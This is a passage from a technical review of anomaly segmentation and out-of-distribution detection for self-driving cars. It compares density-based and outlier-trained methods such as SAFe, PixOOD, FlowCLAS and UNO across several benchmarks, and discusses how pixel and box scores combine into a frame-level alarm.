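DINOv3's larger patches cannot fully explain its losses, although De Martino and colleagues attribute the losses to them. At a width of 896 pixels, DINOv3 has 56 patches across the image and an AP of 24.9%, while DINOv2 at 640 pixels has only 45 patches and reaches 39.5%.

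### How SAFe combines features, flows and segments

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses two frozen DINOv3 backbones, a transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. (It is unrelated to *SAFE* by Wilson and colleagues.) The transformer relates distant parts of the scene to each other, while ConvNeXt keeps more local detail. SAFe takes the transformer's final feature map and ConvNeXt's last two, res4 and res5. Positions are 16 pixels apart in the transformer's map and res4, and 32 pixels apart in res5.

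Each map has its own normalizing flow, which treats every position as a separate sample. The flow maps a feature vector $z$ to a vector $u$ through 16 coupling steps that depend on the class $y$. Instead of one standard Gaussian, each class has its own, with a learned mean and diagonal covariance:

$$\log p(z\mid y)=\log\mathcal N\big(u;\mu_y,\operatorname{diag}(\sigma_y^2)\big)+\sum_{j,i}\log s_{j,i},$$

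where $s_{j,i}$ is the scale that step $j$ applies to feature $i$. During training, the Cityscapes labels supply $y$. At test time the class is unknown, so SAFe adds up the densities of all classes, weighted by their frequency $P(y)$ in the training data:

$$p(z)=\sum_y P(y)\,p(z\mid y).$$

The weights penalise rare classes only slightly. A class with a frequency of 0.001 loses 6.9 in log density, while the log density of ordinary vectors with 1,024 Gaussian features has a standard deviation of about 23.

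To put the three flows on one scale, SAFe normalises each map by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, while the mean is 22 and the standard deviation 39. One extreme value thus barely affects the MAD. This matters because the images that supply the statistics contain anomalies. With $\tilde S$ for a normalised map, the anomaly score is

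$$S=-\big(\tilde S_{\text{transformer}}+\tilde S_{\text{res4}}+\tilde S_{\text{res5}}\big),$$

after enlarging the res5 map to match the others.

The next step uses SAM3, a large pretrained model that outlines objects indicated by points or by text. Given a regular grid of points, SAM3 returns soft masks $M_n$ without class labels. SAFe computes the mean score $s_n$ inside each mask and gives every pixel a weighted average over the masks that cover it:

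$$S_{\text{seg}}=\frac{\sum_n s_nM_n}{\sum_n M_n}.$$

Averaging scores within each mask fills holes in an object's scores, but a bad mask can dilute the score of a small object. Suppose a road mask of 10,000 pixels includes a 100-pixel obstacle. The obstacle's pixels each score 10 and the rest score 0, so the mask's mean is 0.1. If SAM3 also outlines the obstacle separately, the obstacle's pixels get the average of the two masks' means, 10 and 0.1, which is about 5. Otherwise, they get 0.1.

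Finally, SAFe prompts SAM3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives every pixel in the resulting masks the lowest score in the image.

### Where SAFe's gains come from

The table gives averages over RoadAnomaly and the Static and Lost & Found validation sets of Fishyscapes. FPR95 counts anomalous pixels as positive.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt res5, pretrained on ImageNet labels | 51.9% | 17.7% |
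| ConvNeXt res5, DINOv3 | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| The same, with a flow that ignores class | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| Transformer, DINOv3 | 77.5% | 3.4% |
| All three DINOv3 maps | 82.5% | 3.4% |
| With averaging in segments | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| With averaging and suppression | 91.5% | 5.6% |

Replacing ImageNet pretraining with DINOv3 in the same architecture adds 17 points of AP. The two kinds of pretraining use different images, so the gain cannot be attributed to avoiding labels alone. Conditioning the normalizing flow on class adds 11 points. Delić and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours on the same DINOv3 features, so it is unclear whether a flow is necessary.

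The segments add nine points of AP but also raise the average FPR95. Delić and colleagues applied the same two steps to PixOOD to separate the segments' effect from the density model's. The table also includes PixOOD's unified score, which Vojíř and colleagues tested on the same images.

| Score | RoadAnomaly: AP | RoadAnomaly: FPR95 | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
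| PixOOD | 66.4% | 27.9% | 40.6% | 8.9% |
| PixOOD, averaging and suppression | 77.8% | 14.9% | 73.1% | 5.2% |
| PixOOD, unified score | 84.1% | 10.9% | 69.4% | 4.8% |
| SAFe without SAM3 | 89.7% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| SAFe, averaging only | 92.7% | 7.7% | 77.2% | 6.7% |
| SAFe, averaging and suppression | 93.7% | 5.8% | 81.3% | 11.0% |

SAFe's flows look far better than PixOOD, but much of their lead on small obstacles comes from SAM3's segments, which any pixel score could use. When the two methods are compared with the unified score and without SAM3, SAFe has a higher AP than PixOOD on RoadAnomaly but a lower AP on Lost & Found.

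### When suppression hides an obstacle

On Lost & Found, suppression improved AP from 77.2% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. Suppression can only lower a pixel's score, so FPR95 could not have risen if only ordinary pixels had been suppressed. SAM3's masks for road and the other classes must therefore have covered some obstacle pixels. The figures do not show whether the masks covered the edges of obstacles or whole obstacles.

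A suppressed obstacle gets the lowest score in its image, so no threshold can flag it without flagging everything else. The fallen tree from the earlier example is especially at risk because SAM3 could correctly label it "vegetation". It could likewise label a heap of soil on the road "terrain". Subtracting a fixed penalty instead would still let a very unusual region trigger an alarm, but would probably cause more false alarms.

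### Tests in another country and with other backbones

The ISSU benchmark uses images of Indian roads and compares methods trained on similar images with methods trained on Cityscapes. On single images, with scoring limited to the road, training on Cityscapes instead lowered SAFe's AP only from 95.8% to 93.8%, and PixOOD's from 93.1% to 92.3%. The AP of RbA, a segmenter trained with example outliers, fell from 95.8% to 76.1%. Unfamiliar asphalt had made earlier density scores much less accurate, so these results are good evidence that such changes affect frozen features less.

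On the whole image, however, SAFe's AP fell from 58.8% to 32.1%. Even with DINO features, PixOOD flags mountains, unfamiliar city views and unusual cars. Vojíř and colleagues explain that it learns which appearances occurred in training, not what a class means.

A large pretrained backbone does not by itself guarantee good scores. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) uses InternImage, a convolutional network with 256 million parameters in its larger version. The method divides each image's features into five clusters and flags a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a low maximum logit. On RoadAnomaly, its AP was only 50.0% and its FPR95 was 61.6%. But this is weak evidence about frozen self-supervised features, because the backbone had been fine-tuned on Cityscapes labels and a small object is unlikely to get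 its own cluster when there are only five.

The dense nearest-neighbour score is stronger evidence against the idea that frozen self-supervised features give better scores. It reached 85.4% on RoadAnomaly with a transformer trained for segmentation on Cityscapes labels, slightly more than PixOOD's unified score, so self-supervised features are not necessary for finding large anomalies.

### Asking a foundation model about each box

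A foundation model can check a detected object's label directly. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) prompts SAM3 with the name of each class that the detector reports. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, the prompt is "cow". The detector's box is scored by the highest confidence among SAM3's boxes for that class that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.2. If there is no such box, the object counts as unknown. The method is zero-shot, so it needs no training on the driving data, and it fits no density model.

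The table shows results for the Deformable DETR detector with BDD100K as in-distribution data, on a subset of the usual test images. Known objects are the positive class for FPR95 here. The Mahalanobis distance uses pretrained features of the cropped objects. RONIN repaints each object as its predicted class and compares the result with the original.

| Method | MS-COCO: AUROC | MS-COCO: FPR95 | OpenImages: AUROC | OpenImages: FPR95 |
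|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 78.3% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 59.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.7% | 31.8% | 93.8% | 23.3% |
| RONIN | 92.9% | 26.0% | 91.9% | 23.3% |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 98.5% | 4.6% | 98.4% | 5.0% |

On the full test sets, SAM3-O2D2's AUROC was 98.0% and 98.5%. PLUM averaged 94.4% with the same type of detector.

However, the benchmark overstates how well this approach works, because known and unknown objects never share an image. If SAM3's box may lie anywhere in the image, AUROC rises to 99.4% and 99.6%, so checking whether the image contains any car works better than checking whether the detected object is a car. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore also tested a PASCAL-VOC detector on MS-COCO images that contain both known and unknown objects. AUROC was 94.1% and FPR95 was 16.2%, and checking the location helped on these images.

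Small objects are harder here too. With PASCAL-VOC as the in-distribution data, the method accepted 21.7% of small unknown objects and 3.7% of large ones. It can also accept an unknown object that resembles a known class, such as a pineapple that both models label "potted plant".

### Could a car run a second backbone?

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation GPU, and SAM3 accounts for 75% of that. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 m in 7.7 seconds. Without SAM3, the remaining steps take about 1.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 m. PixOOD takes 4.7 seconds for an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels, or 1.2 seconds without enlarging the features.

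SAM3-O2D2 adds about 0.1 seconds to the detector's runtime on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The image encoder takes 63 milliseconds, and prompting for one to three classes takes another 36 to 53 milliseconds. Many of the test photographs contain only one detected class, but street scenes often contain more. To limit the time, Görnhardt and colleagues propose checking only the three classes with the lowest detector confidence and accepting all other objects unchecked.

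A small backbone can already run in real time on hardware suited to a vehicle. De Martino and colleagues moved PixOOD's scoring from the CPU to the GPU, replaced the density calculation with a lookup table, and compiled the network for a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. With the smallest DINOv2 backbone they tested and images 640 pixels wide, speed rose from 4 to 75 frames per second. Each frame takes 13 milliseconds, about a third of the 40 milliseconds available at 25 frames per second.

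But the 87.5% AP on Lost and Found came from images 2,048 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, one patch covers about 45 × 45 pixels of the original image, and the box at 60 m fills only 5% of that patch. At 896 pixels, the system still runs at 35 frames per second, but this leaves less time for the car's other networks.

Using the frozen backbone for ordinary segmentation as well would avoid running a second backbone. SAFe's flows can assign classes, but their mean IoU on ISSU was 64.5%, compared with 73.8% for the best fine-tuned segmenter.

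## How do density scores rank against methods trained on example outliers?

PixOOD and SAFe fit their density models without example outliers, but many of their strongest rivals train on them. Developers cut objects out of another dataset, usually MS-COCO, and paste them into Cityscapes street scenes at random sizes and positions. As Lee, Leveugle and colleagues write in *FlowCLAS* (2024), the mixed image is

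$$I_{\text{mix}}=(1-M)\odot I_{\text{street}}+M\odot I_{\text{object}},$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 on the pasted object and 0 elsewhere. Training then teaches the network to give high anomaly scores where $M=1$ and low ones everywhere else. This is outlier exposure applied to pixels.

### Losses for pasted objects

PEBAL, by Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, trains the segmenter's energy score directly. For a pixel with energy $E$, one part of the loss is

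$$\max(0,\,E+12)^2\ \text{ if known},\qquad \max(0,\,-6-E)^2\ \text{ if pasted}.$$

Known pixels should have energies below −12 and pasted pixels above −6. An energy of −10 gives a penalty of 4 for a known pixel and 16 for a pasted one.

The second part adds an "anomaly" class, which lets the network abstain from choosing a known one. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct known class and $p_a$ that of the anomaly class, the loss for a known pixel is

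$$-\log\!\left(p_y+\frac{p_a}{E^2}\right).$$

The paper prints logits inside the logarithm, which needs positive values. Putting all the probability on the anomaly class gives a loss of 5.0 at an energy of −12 but only 3.6 at −6, so the penalty for abstaining is smaller where the energy already suggests an anomaly. On the 1,203 test images of the original Lost and Found dataset, AP was 70.2% with the energy loss alone, 72.7% with the abstention loss alone and 77.2% with both. Tian and colleagues fine-tune only the segmenter's last block, which lowers its mean IoU on Cityscapes by at most 0.7 points.

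Residual pattern learning (RPL) keeps the segmenter frozen and trains an added block. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes RPL's loss as contrastive. Such a loss pulls the vectors of known pixels together and pushes them away from the vectors of pasted pixels.

Mask-based methods build on Mask2Former, a segmenter that predicts a set of soft masks and classifies each mask instead of each pixel. Suppose mask $q$ has the value $m_q(i)$ at pixel $i$ and belongs to class $k$ with probability $c_{qk}$. The pixel's score for class $k$, in the notation of Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, is then

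$$P_k(i)=\sum_q c_{qk}\,m_q(i).$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not sum to one, so a pixel that no known object's mask covers can score low for every class. RbA ("rejected by all") uses low scores across all classes to detect anomalies, and fine-tuning on pasted objects lowers the class scores on those objects further. Mask2Anomaly changes the network's attention and adds a contrastive loss on pasted objects. UNO treats pasted objects as an additional class and combines the evidence for that class with the network's uncertainty about the known classes.

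### Why a likelihood ratio can help

Hybrid methods use pasted objects together with a density model. DenseHybrid, for example, trains one segmenter both to model the density of known pixels and to recognise pasted ones. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, replace the density of known features, $p_{\text{in}}$, with a ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(f)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(f)}{p_{\text{in}}(f)},$$

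where $p_{\text{out}}$ describes the features of pasted objects.

The ratio can correct errors caused by inputs that are likely under almost any model. Suppose a plain grey box has a log density of −100 under the known model and an ordinary car has −150. Density alone ranks the box as more familiar. If the log densities under the outlier model are −90 for the box and −170 for the car, the log ratios are +10 and −20, which correctly rank the box as more of an outlier. The ratio also helps with rare classes, since a train with a low density under the known model is not flagged if its density under the outlier model is lower still.

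But the ratio can also miss unknown objects whose features differ from those of the pasted objects. Suppose that along some axis, known features have mean 0 and pasted ones have mean 4, both with variance 1. The log ratio at feature value $f$ is then $4f-8$. An unknown object at $f=-6$ is six standard deviations from the known mean, so its Mahalanobis distance would flag it. But its log ratio is −32, lower than the −8 at the known mean, so the ratio ranks it as more familiar than an average known object.

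Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to limit this kind of extrapolation. Their method, ULRE, fits neither density. It trains a classifier to give the probability $p$ that a feature vector comes from a pasted object. With equal numbers of known and pasted vectors, Bayes' rule makes $p/(1-p)$ equal to the ratio if the classifier is exact. The network outputs two amounts of evidence, $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$, and computes

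$$p=\frac{e_{\text{out}}+1}{e_{\text{in}}+e_{\text{out}}+2}.$$

With 98 units of evidence for "known" and none for "unknown", $p$ is 0.01. With no evidence for either, $p$ is 0.5, so a vector unlike anything in training should rank above ordinary known pixels. But the loss controls the evidence only at training vectors, so the evidence isn't guaranteed to stay small elsewhere. In a one-dimensional test, the classifier did extrapolate less confidently than an ordinary one.

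Nayal, Shoeb and Güney's own method, the unknown estimation module (UEM), adds 788,000 parameters to a frozen segmenter of 101 million. Its score is

$$\log p_{\text{out}}-\log p_{\text{in}}-\max_k \ell_k ,$$

where $\ell_k$ are the segmenter's class logits. The module can use Gaussian mixtures for the first two terms. In the version that did best on hidden test images, linear layers supply all three terms, so this "likelihood ratio" contains no fitted density.

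FlowCLAS keeps a normalizing flow. It trains the flow to give known pixels a high likelihood and adds a contrastive loss on the flow's output vectors. For two vectors $z$ and $z^+$ of the same kind, both known or both pasted, this loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{z\cdot z^-/\tau}},$$

where the $z^-$ are vectors of the other kind and $\tau=0.13$. With one $z^-$, the loss is 0.69 if both products are 0.9, and 0.002 if the product with $z^-$ falls to 0.1. At test time FlowCLAS uses only the density of the output vector under a Gaussian. It omits the determinant in the change-of-variables formula, so its score is no longer the density of the original features.

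### Adding outliers on the same backbone

The UEM and FlowCLAS studies both compare scores trained with and without example outliers, using a DINOv2 backbone of the same size. The table shows results for the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images and RoadAnomaly. In every table of this section, FPR95 counts anomalous pixels as positive.

| Score | Outliers | Lost & Found: AP | Lost & Found: FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: AP | RoadAnomaly: FPR95 |
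|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | No | 15.0% | 40.7% | 64.8% | 28.3% |
| UEM ratio | Yes | 79.0% | 1.6% | 92.9% | 9.0% |
| Flow | No | 62.6% | 7.2% | 57.8% | 23.7% |
| Flow trained to make outliers unlikely | Yes | 77.9% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 9.9% |
| FlowCLAS | Yes | 80.7% | 1.4% | 90.6% | 5.0% |

In both studies, training on outliers raised AP on RoadAnomaly, by 28 to 33 points. On Lost & Found, the gain was 64 points over the Gaussian mixtures but only 18 over the flow, which already scored much higher there. Most of UEM's gain comes from learning what pasted objects look like. Its outlier term alone reached 88.5% on RoadAnomaly and 63.5% on Lost & Found, and the full ratio added 4 and 15 points, respectively.

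Training the flow with a contrastive loss worked only slightly better than training it to assign low likelihood to pasted objects. Both worked far better than training it on known pixels alone, so the choice of loss matters less than including outliers in training.

### The ranking in September 2026

The next table compares complete methods, using results published by September 2026. Each cell gives AP followed by FPR95, in percent. Lost & Found means the 100 Fishyscapes validation images. RoadAnomaly has 60 public images. The labels of the two SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) tracks are hidden.

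| Method | Outlier data | Backbone | Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly | SMIYC anomaly track | SMIYC obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | WideResNet-38 | 56.6, 11.2 | 14.4, 81.1 | 20.0, 87.0 | 20.9, 13.1 |
| Dense nearest neighbours | No | Vision transformer | 69.8, 7.5 | 79.8, 18.2 | 88.9, – | 72.7, – |
| PixOOD | No | DINOv2 | 40.6, 8.9 | 66.4, 27.9 | 68.9, 54.3 | 88.9, 0.3 |
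| SAFe | No | DINOv3 | 81.3, 11.0 | 93.7, 5.8 | 95.9, 4.1 | 95.5, 0.04 |
| PEBAL | Yes | WideResNet-38 | 58.8, 4.8 | 45.1, 44.6 | 49.1, 40.8 | 5.0, 12.7 |
| RPL | Yes | WideResNet-38 | 70.6, 2.5 | 71.6, 17.7 | 83.5, 11.7 | 85.9, 0.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | ResNet-50 | 46.0, 4.4 | 79.7, 13.5 | 88.7, 14.6 | 93.2, 0.2 |
| RbA | Yes | Swin-B | 70.8, 6.3 | 85.4, 6.9 | 90.9, 11.6 | 91.8, 0.5 |
| UNO | Yes | Swin-L | 81.8, 1.3 | 88.5, 7.4 | 96.3, 2.0 | 93.2, 0.2 |
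| UEM, linear version | Yes | DINOv2 | 72.8, 2.6 | 90.9, 8.0 | 95.6, 4.7 | 94.4, 0.1 |
| FlowCLAS | Yes | DINOv2 | 88.8, 0.7 | 93.0, 3.3 | 94.3, 6.6 | 94.2, 0.1 |
| LARAD | Yes | DINOv2 | 77.8, 11.6 | 94.1, 4.0 | 96.6, 2.5 | 90.6, 0.07 |

The Mahalanobis distance's false-positive rates on the two SMIYC tracks come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Delić and colleagues also list a stronger RbA entry than the one in the table, with 94.5% on the anomaly track and 95.1% on the obstacle track. They list ULRE at 94.2% and 91.1%. MultiShiftSeg, which trains on generated images, reached 95.3% on the obstacle track.

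A density method that uses no outlier data has the highest AP on the obstacle track, by only 0.2 points, and trails LARAD by 0.7 points on the anomaly track. The plain Mahalanobis distance is far behind on three of the four test sets. On Lost & Found, it comes within about two points of PEBAL on the same segmenter, but its false-positive rate is more than twice as high.

SAFe trails most clearly on Lost & Found. If 0.3% of the pixels are anomalous and the threshold catches 95% of them, only about 2.5% of the pixels SAFe flags are anomalous, compared with nearly 30% for FlowCLAS. LARAD is also much faster than SAFe, taking 0.07 seconds per image instead of 7.7, although it ran on a faster graphics card and smaller images.

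SAFe does well at separating individual objects. On the obstacle images of *OoDIS*, its AP over object masks was 41.7%, compared with 27.2% for UGainS and 17.2% for Mask2Anomaly. Much of this lead probably comes from SAM3, since it supplies the masks.

Some published tables mix results that are not comparable. In LARAD's paper, LARAD trails PixOOD on Lost & Found, 77.8% to 93.6%. But the 93.6% matches PixOOD's result on the road area alone, while the other entries cover whole images. The same table lists UNO's result on the hidden test images, 74.8%, beside validation results for other methods.

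### How much comes from the backbone?

Nearly all the newest entries in the ranking use DINO features, so their lead over older methods does not show that their scoring methods are better. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney tested this by applying the PEBAL and RbA scores to their own DINOv2 segmenter. PEBAL's AP rose from 45.1% to 93.0% on RoadAnomaly, about the same as the 92.9% for the version of UEM in their comparison, but fell from 58.8% to 51.1% on Lost & Found. RbA gained four points on RoadAnomaly and lost 21 on Lost & Found, probably because its score was designed for Mask2Former's separate masks.

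The FlowCLAS study found a similarly large effect. The method's AP on Lost & Found was 15.0% with an older DINO transformer trained on ImageNet and 81.0% with a DINOv2 transformer, which has nearly the same architecture but was trained on far more images. That 66-point difference is larger than any gain from changing the loss. DINOv2 features helped UNO less, which gained four points on Lost & Found but lost 13 on RoadAnomaly.

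Segments from a second model also confound the comparison. SAFe uses SAM3, and FlowCLAS smooths its scores with SAM 2 masks. Without these masks, FlowCLAS has an AP of 86.1% on Lost & Found and SAFe has 60.4%. On RoadAnomaly they are much closer, at 92.0% and 89.7%.

Delić and colleagues also applied SAFe's two SAM3 steps to UNO. On Lost & Found, UNO's AP rose from 81.8% to 89.1% with an FPR95 of 1.1%, staying well ahead of SAFe's 81.3% and 11.0%. On RoadAnomaly, UNO with the same steps reached 88.6% AP, five points below SAFe. Density scoring therefore competes well on large anomalies, but training on outliers still works clearly better on the small obstacles of Lost & Found.

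### Do pasted objects give the answer away?

MS-COCO contains cows, sheep and elephants, and RoadAnomaly shows animals on roads, so a network trained to flag a pasted cow has an easier test than one that has never seen an example outlier. The OoDIS rules explicitly allow MS-COCO objects in training. Tian and colleagues excluded images with objects from their validation and test sets, then drew 297 images from the rest. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney describe pasting randomly chosen MS-COCO objects.

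The match between training and test objects seems to matter less than one might expect. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL on pasted objects from 1% of the MS-COCO classes, in effect one class, which could be an object rarely seen on roads, such as a dining table. AP on Lost & Found averaged 53.6% over six random selections, compared with 57.9% when they used three-quarters of the classes. The plain energy score on the same segmenter scored 16.1%. This agrees with the detection results of Ilyas and colleagues, where removing the painted object types that matched the test set made little difference.

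A network could also learn to recognise the pasting itself, such as a hard edge or mismatched lighting. This would raise its score on the Static part of Fishyscapes, where the test objects are pasted too. On the Static validation images, PEBAL raised AP from 41.7% for the plain energy score to 92.1%. But it gained almost as much on Lost & Found, where the obstacles were really on the road, so it must have learned more than how to recognise pasting.

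Mu, Chen and Xu suspect that networks learn to flag unusual textures. Such a network would miss a rubbish bin in the driving lane, because bins are familiar from the pavement. They therefore cut background objects out of Cityscapes and pasted them onto the road, producing over 6,000 training images after manual filtering. Adding these images raised LARAD's AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%, though the gain may also come from more training images. Density models have the same problem, because one that scores each position separately may rate a familiar bin as normal wherever it stands.

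### Small and overlapping test sets

The top methods' scores are close, and a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one method is better. In the anomaly track, one image is 1% of the data, and a large animal close to the camera can outweigh many small objects. PEBAL's results on Lost & Found had a standard deviation of about three to four points when only the choice of outlier classes changed.

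Methods can also be tuned on the public sets. Tian and colleagues chose their checkpoints on the Fishyscapes validation images, where PEBAL's AP was 58.8%, compared with 44.2% on the hidden Lost & Found images. UNO's AP fell by seven points between the same two sets. The ranking uses Lost & Found validation results for SAFe, UEM and FlowCLAS, so these may also be too high.

RoadAnomaly and the anomaly track also overlap. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the track's dataset as a refined and extended RoadAnomaly, and EPFL, which hosts the older set, confirms that it is now part of the benchmark. A method tuned on RoadAnomaly's 60 public images may therefore already be adapted to some of the track's hidden images. The obstacle track avoids this overlap because the benchmark's organisers recorded it themselves.

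### Indian roads and poor visibility

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test, ISSU. It has 3,436 training images from Indian roads, 980 single test images and 1,138 test frames from videos recorded with different cameras. Of the test images, 402 show low light, and others show rain or fog. An object counts as an anomaly if it lies within two metres of the road and could damage a vehicle or force it to change course.

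The table shows how methods trained on Cityscapes performed on ISSU. Each cell gives AP followed by FPR95, in percent. The "road" columns count only the road area and the anomalies.

| Method | Outlier data | Road, single images | Road, video | Whole scene, single images | Whole scene, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | No | 93.8, 1.7 | 85.8, 4.8 | 32.1, 16.9 | 28.7, 20.4 |
| PixOOD | No | 92.3, 5.1 | 84.3, 10.8 | 11.4, 73.7 | 4.8, 80.7 |
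| PEBAL | Yes | 73.6, 40.8 | 29.4, 67.1 | 48.3, 64.9 | 16.1, 79.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 63.3, 45.8 | 30.7, 81.3 | 37.5, 79.8 | 10.7, 91.9 |
| RbA | Yes | 76.1, 68.9 | 37.9, 87.9 | 56.4, 80.7 | 24.6, 91.6 |
| UNO | Yes | 66.3, 90.8 | 49.1, 90.5 | 55.5, 92.9 | 37.2, 92.4 |

On the road area, the two methods trained without outlier data lead by a wide margin. On video frames, SAFe's AP is 37 points higher than the best outlier-trained method's. SAFe keeps most of this lead when all methods train on ISSU images instead, with an AP of 87.4% against 62.1% for EAM, another mask-based method. These gaps are far too large to come from a few images on which SAFe happened to score well.

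However, the outlier data do not seem to have caused the weak results. When Laskar and colleagues tested RbA without outlier training, its AP on the road area of single images was 62.4%, compared with 76.1% with that training, so pasted objects still helped on unfamiliar roads.

The more likely causes are the mask-based architecture and the backbone. All four outlier-trained methods in the table predict masks, including PEBAL, which Laskar and colleagues adapted for this test. When a mask-based network assigns an anomaly to a known object's mask, the whole anomaly can get a low score. RbA and UNO catch 80% of the anomalous pixels with at most 15% false positives, but reaching 95% requires a threshold so low that it flags most of the image. DaCUP, a pixel-based method on an ordinary DeepLabV3 segmenter, had an AP of 86.0% and an FPR95 of 9.2% on the same road images, so some of the robustness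 does not depend on DINO features. The comparison does not include UEM or FlowCLAS, which would show what pasted objects add to a DINOv2 backbone on unfamiliar roads.

On whole scenes, the AP ranking reverses, and RbA and UNO lead SAFe by more than 20 points on single images, because unfamiliar buildings and vehicles also have low feature density. SAFe still has by far the lowest false-positive rate at 95% recall. The mask-based methods are more precise on the anomalies they find easily but miss others almost completely. After training on ISSU images, RbA leads SAFe on single images, with an AP of 79.1% against 58.8% and a false-positive rate of 3.9% against 17.7%, while SAFe leads on video frames.

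The ranking also depends on object size. On single images, PixOOD had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than RbA for small anomalies (44% versus 33%) but a lower one for very large anomalies (20% versus 70%). PixOOD's scores often leave holes in large objects, whereas a single RbA mask can cover a whole truck.

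## How do object and pixel scores become one alarm per frame?

A car can steer around a flagged object, but slowing down or handing control to the driver is a decision about the whole frame. To make that decision automatically, the system must combine about 20 box scores, or about two million pixel scores, into one number and compare it with a threshold. The rule for combining scores largely determines which kinds of novelty trigger the alarm.

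### Six rules on one frame

This invented example uses frames of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. In ordinary frames, each pixel's score is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian plus an offset shared by the whole frame. The offset has a standard deviation of 0.1 and represents everyday changes in light and scenery. In one frame, a small obstacle covers 30 × 30 pixels, each scoring 6. A 0.3 m box would be this size when seen from 20 m by the camera in the earlier example. In another frame, fog raises every pixel's score by 0.3.

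Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the scores and $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots$ the same scores sorted from highest to lowest. The table gives typical results for six rules. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the frame scores for ordinary frames.

| Rule | Formula | Ordinary frame | Alarm above | Obstacle | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_i a_i$ | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | $a_{(1)}$ | 4.97 | 5.48 | 6.00 | 5.27 |
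| Mean of the top $k=500$ | $\frac1k\sum_{j\le k}a_{(j)}$ | 3.74 | 3.91 | 6.00 | 4.04 |
| 99th percentile | $a_{(m)},\ m=0.01n$ | 2.33 | 2.49 | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Pixels above $t=3.09$ | $\#\{i:a_i>t\}$ | 2,100 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Largest connected region above $t$ | $\max_R\lvert R\rvert$ | 2 | 2 | 900 | 2 |

The mean, the 99th percentile and the pixel count catch only the fog, while the maximum and the largest region catch only the obstacle. The mean of the top 500 pixels catches both, and would still do so with $k$ as high as about 20,000. Averaging the top tenth of the pixels, about 210,000, would miss the obstacle because it would raise the score by only 0.02. The pixel count's result also depends on its threshold. With $t=5$, an ordinary frame usually has at most one pixel above it, so the obstacle's 900 pixels stand out.

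The largest region looks better here than it would in practice. Real score maps are enlarged from a coarse grid, so a single high grid value becomes a clump of flagged pixels. Engineers must set the size threshold above these clumps, and a distant obstacle may then be too small to exceed it.

Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) show in *Better than Average* that averaging only the scores above a threshold can make a frame look more familiar when every score rises. If one pixel scores 5, nine score 2.9, and the threshold is 3, the average of the scores above the threshold is 5. If all ten scores rise by 0.2, the nine lower ones cross the threshold and the average falls to 3.3. If a rule instead averages a fixed share of the highest scores, cropping away ordinary sky can raise the result, although nothing unusual in the frame has changed.

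### Twenty chances of a false alarm

Taking the maximum over boxes means that any one box can raise the alarm. If each of 20 known objects has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, the share of ordinary frames with at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

To keep the false-alarm rate per frame at or below 5%, the engineer can divide 5% by the number of boxes, which gives 0.25% per box for 20 boxes. This is the Bonferroni correction. It holds under any dependence between boxes, because the probability of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the probabilities for each box.

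A rank-based score such as PLUM's then needs many more reference boxes. With $n$ reference boxes in a group, the smallest possible rank value is $1/(n+1)$, so every group needs at least 399 to reach 0.25%. PLUM's groups for the largest BDD100K boxes are already too small for a 1% rate, so no box scored against them could trigger an alarm at 0.25%.

The correction also misses more unknown objects. Suppose the scores of known objects follow a standard Gaussian, and those of unknown objects average 3 with the same spread. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate per box catches 91% of the unknown objects, and one with a 0.25% rate catches 58%. If the engineer divides the 5% rate by the actual number of boxes in each frame, the share caught falls from 75% in frames with five boxes to 46% in frames with 50.

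Boxes in one frame share the camera, light and weather, so their scores are correlated. If the 20 Gaussian scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, a 5% false-alarm rate per box produces at least one false alarm in 34% of ordinary frames, compared with 64% if the scores are independent. With perfect correlation, the figure is 5%. The average is one false alarm per frame in all three cases, but correlation concentrates the false alarms in fewer frames. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this correlation, so it is stricter than necessary.

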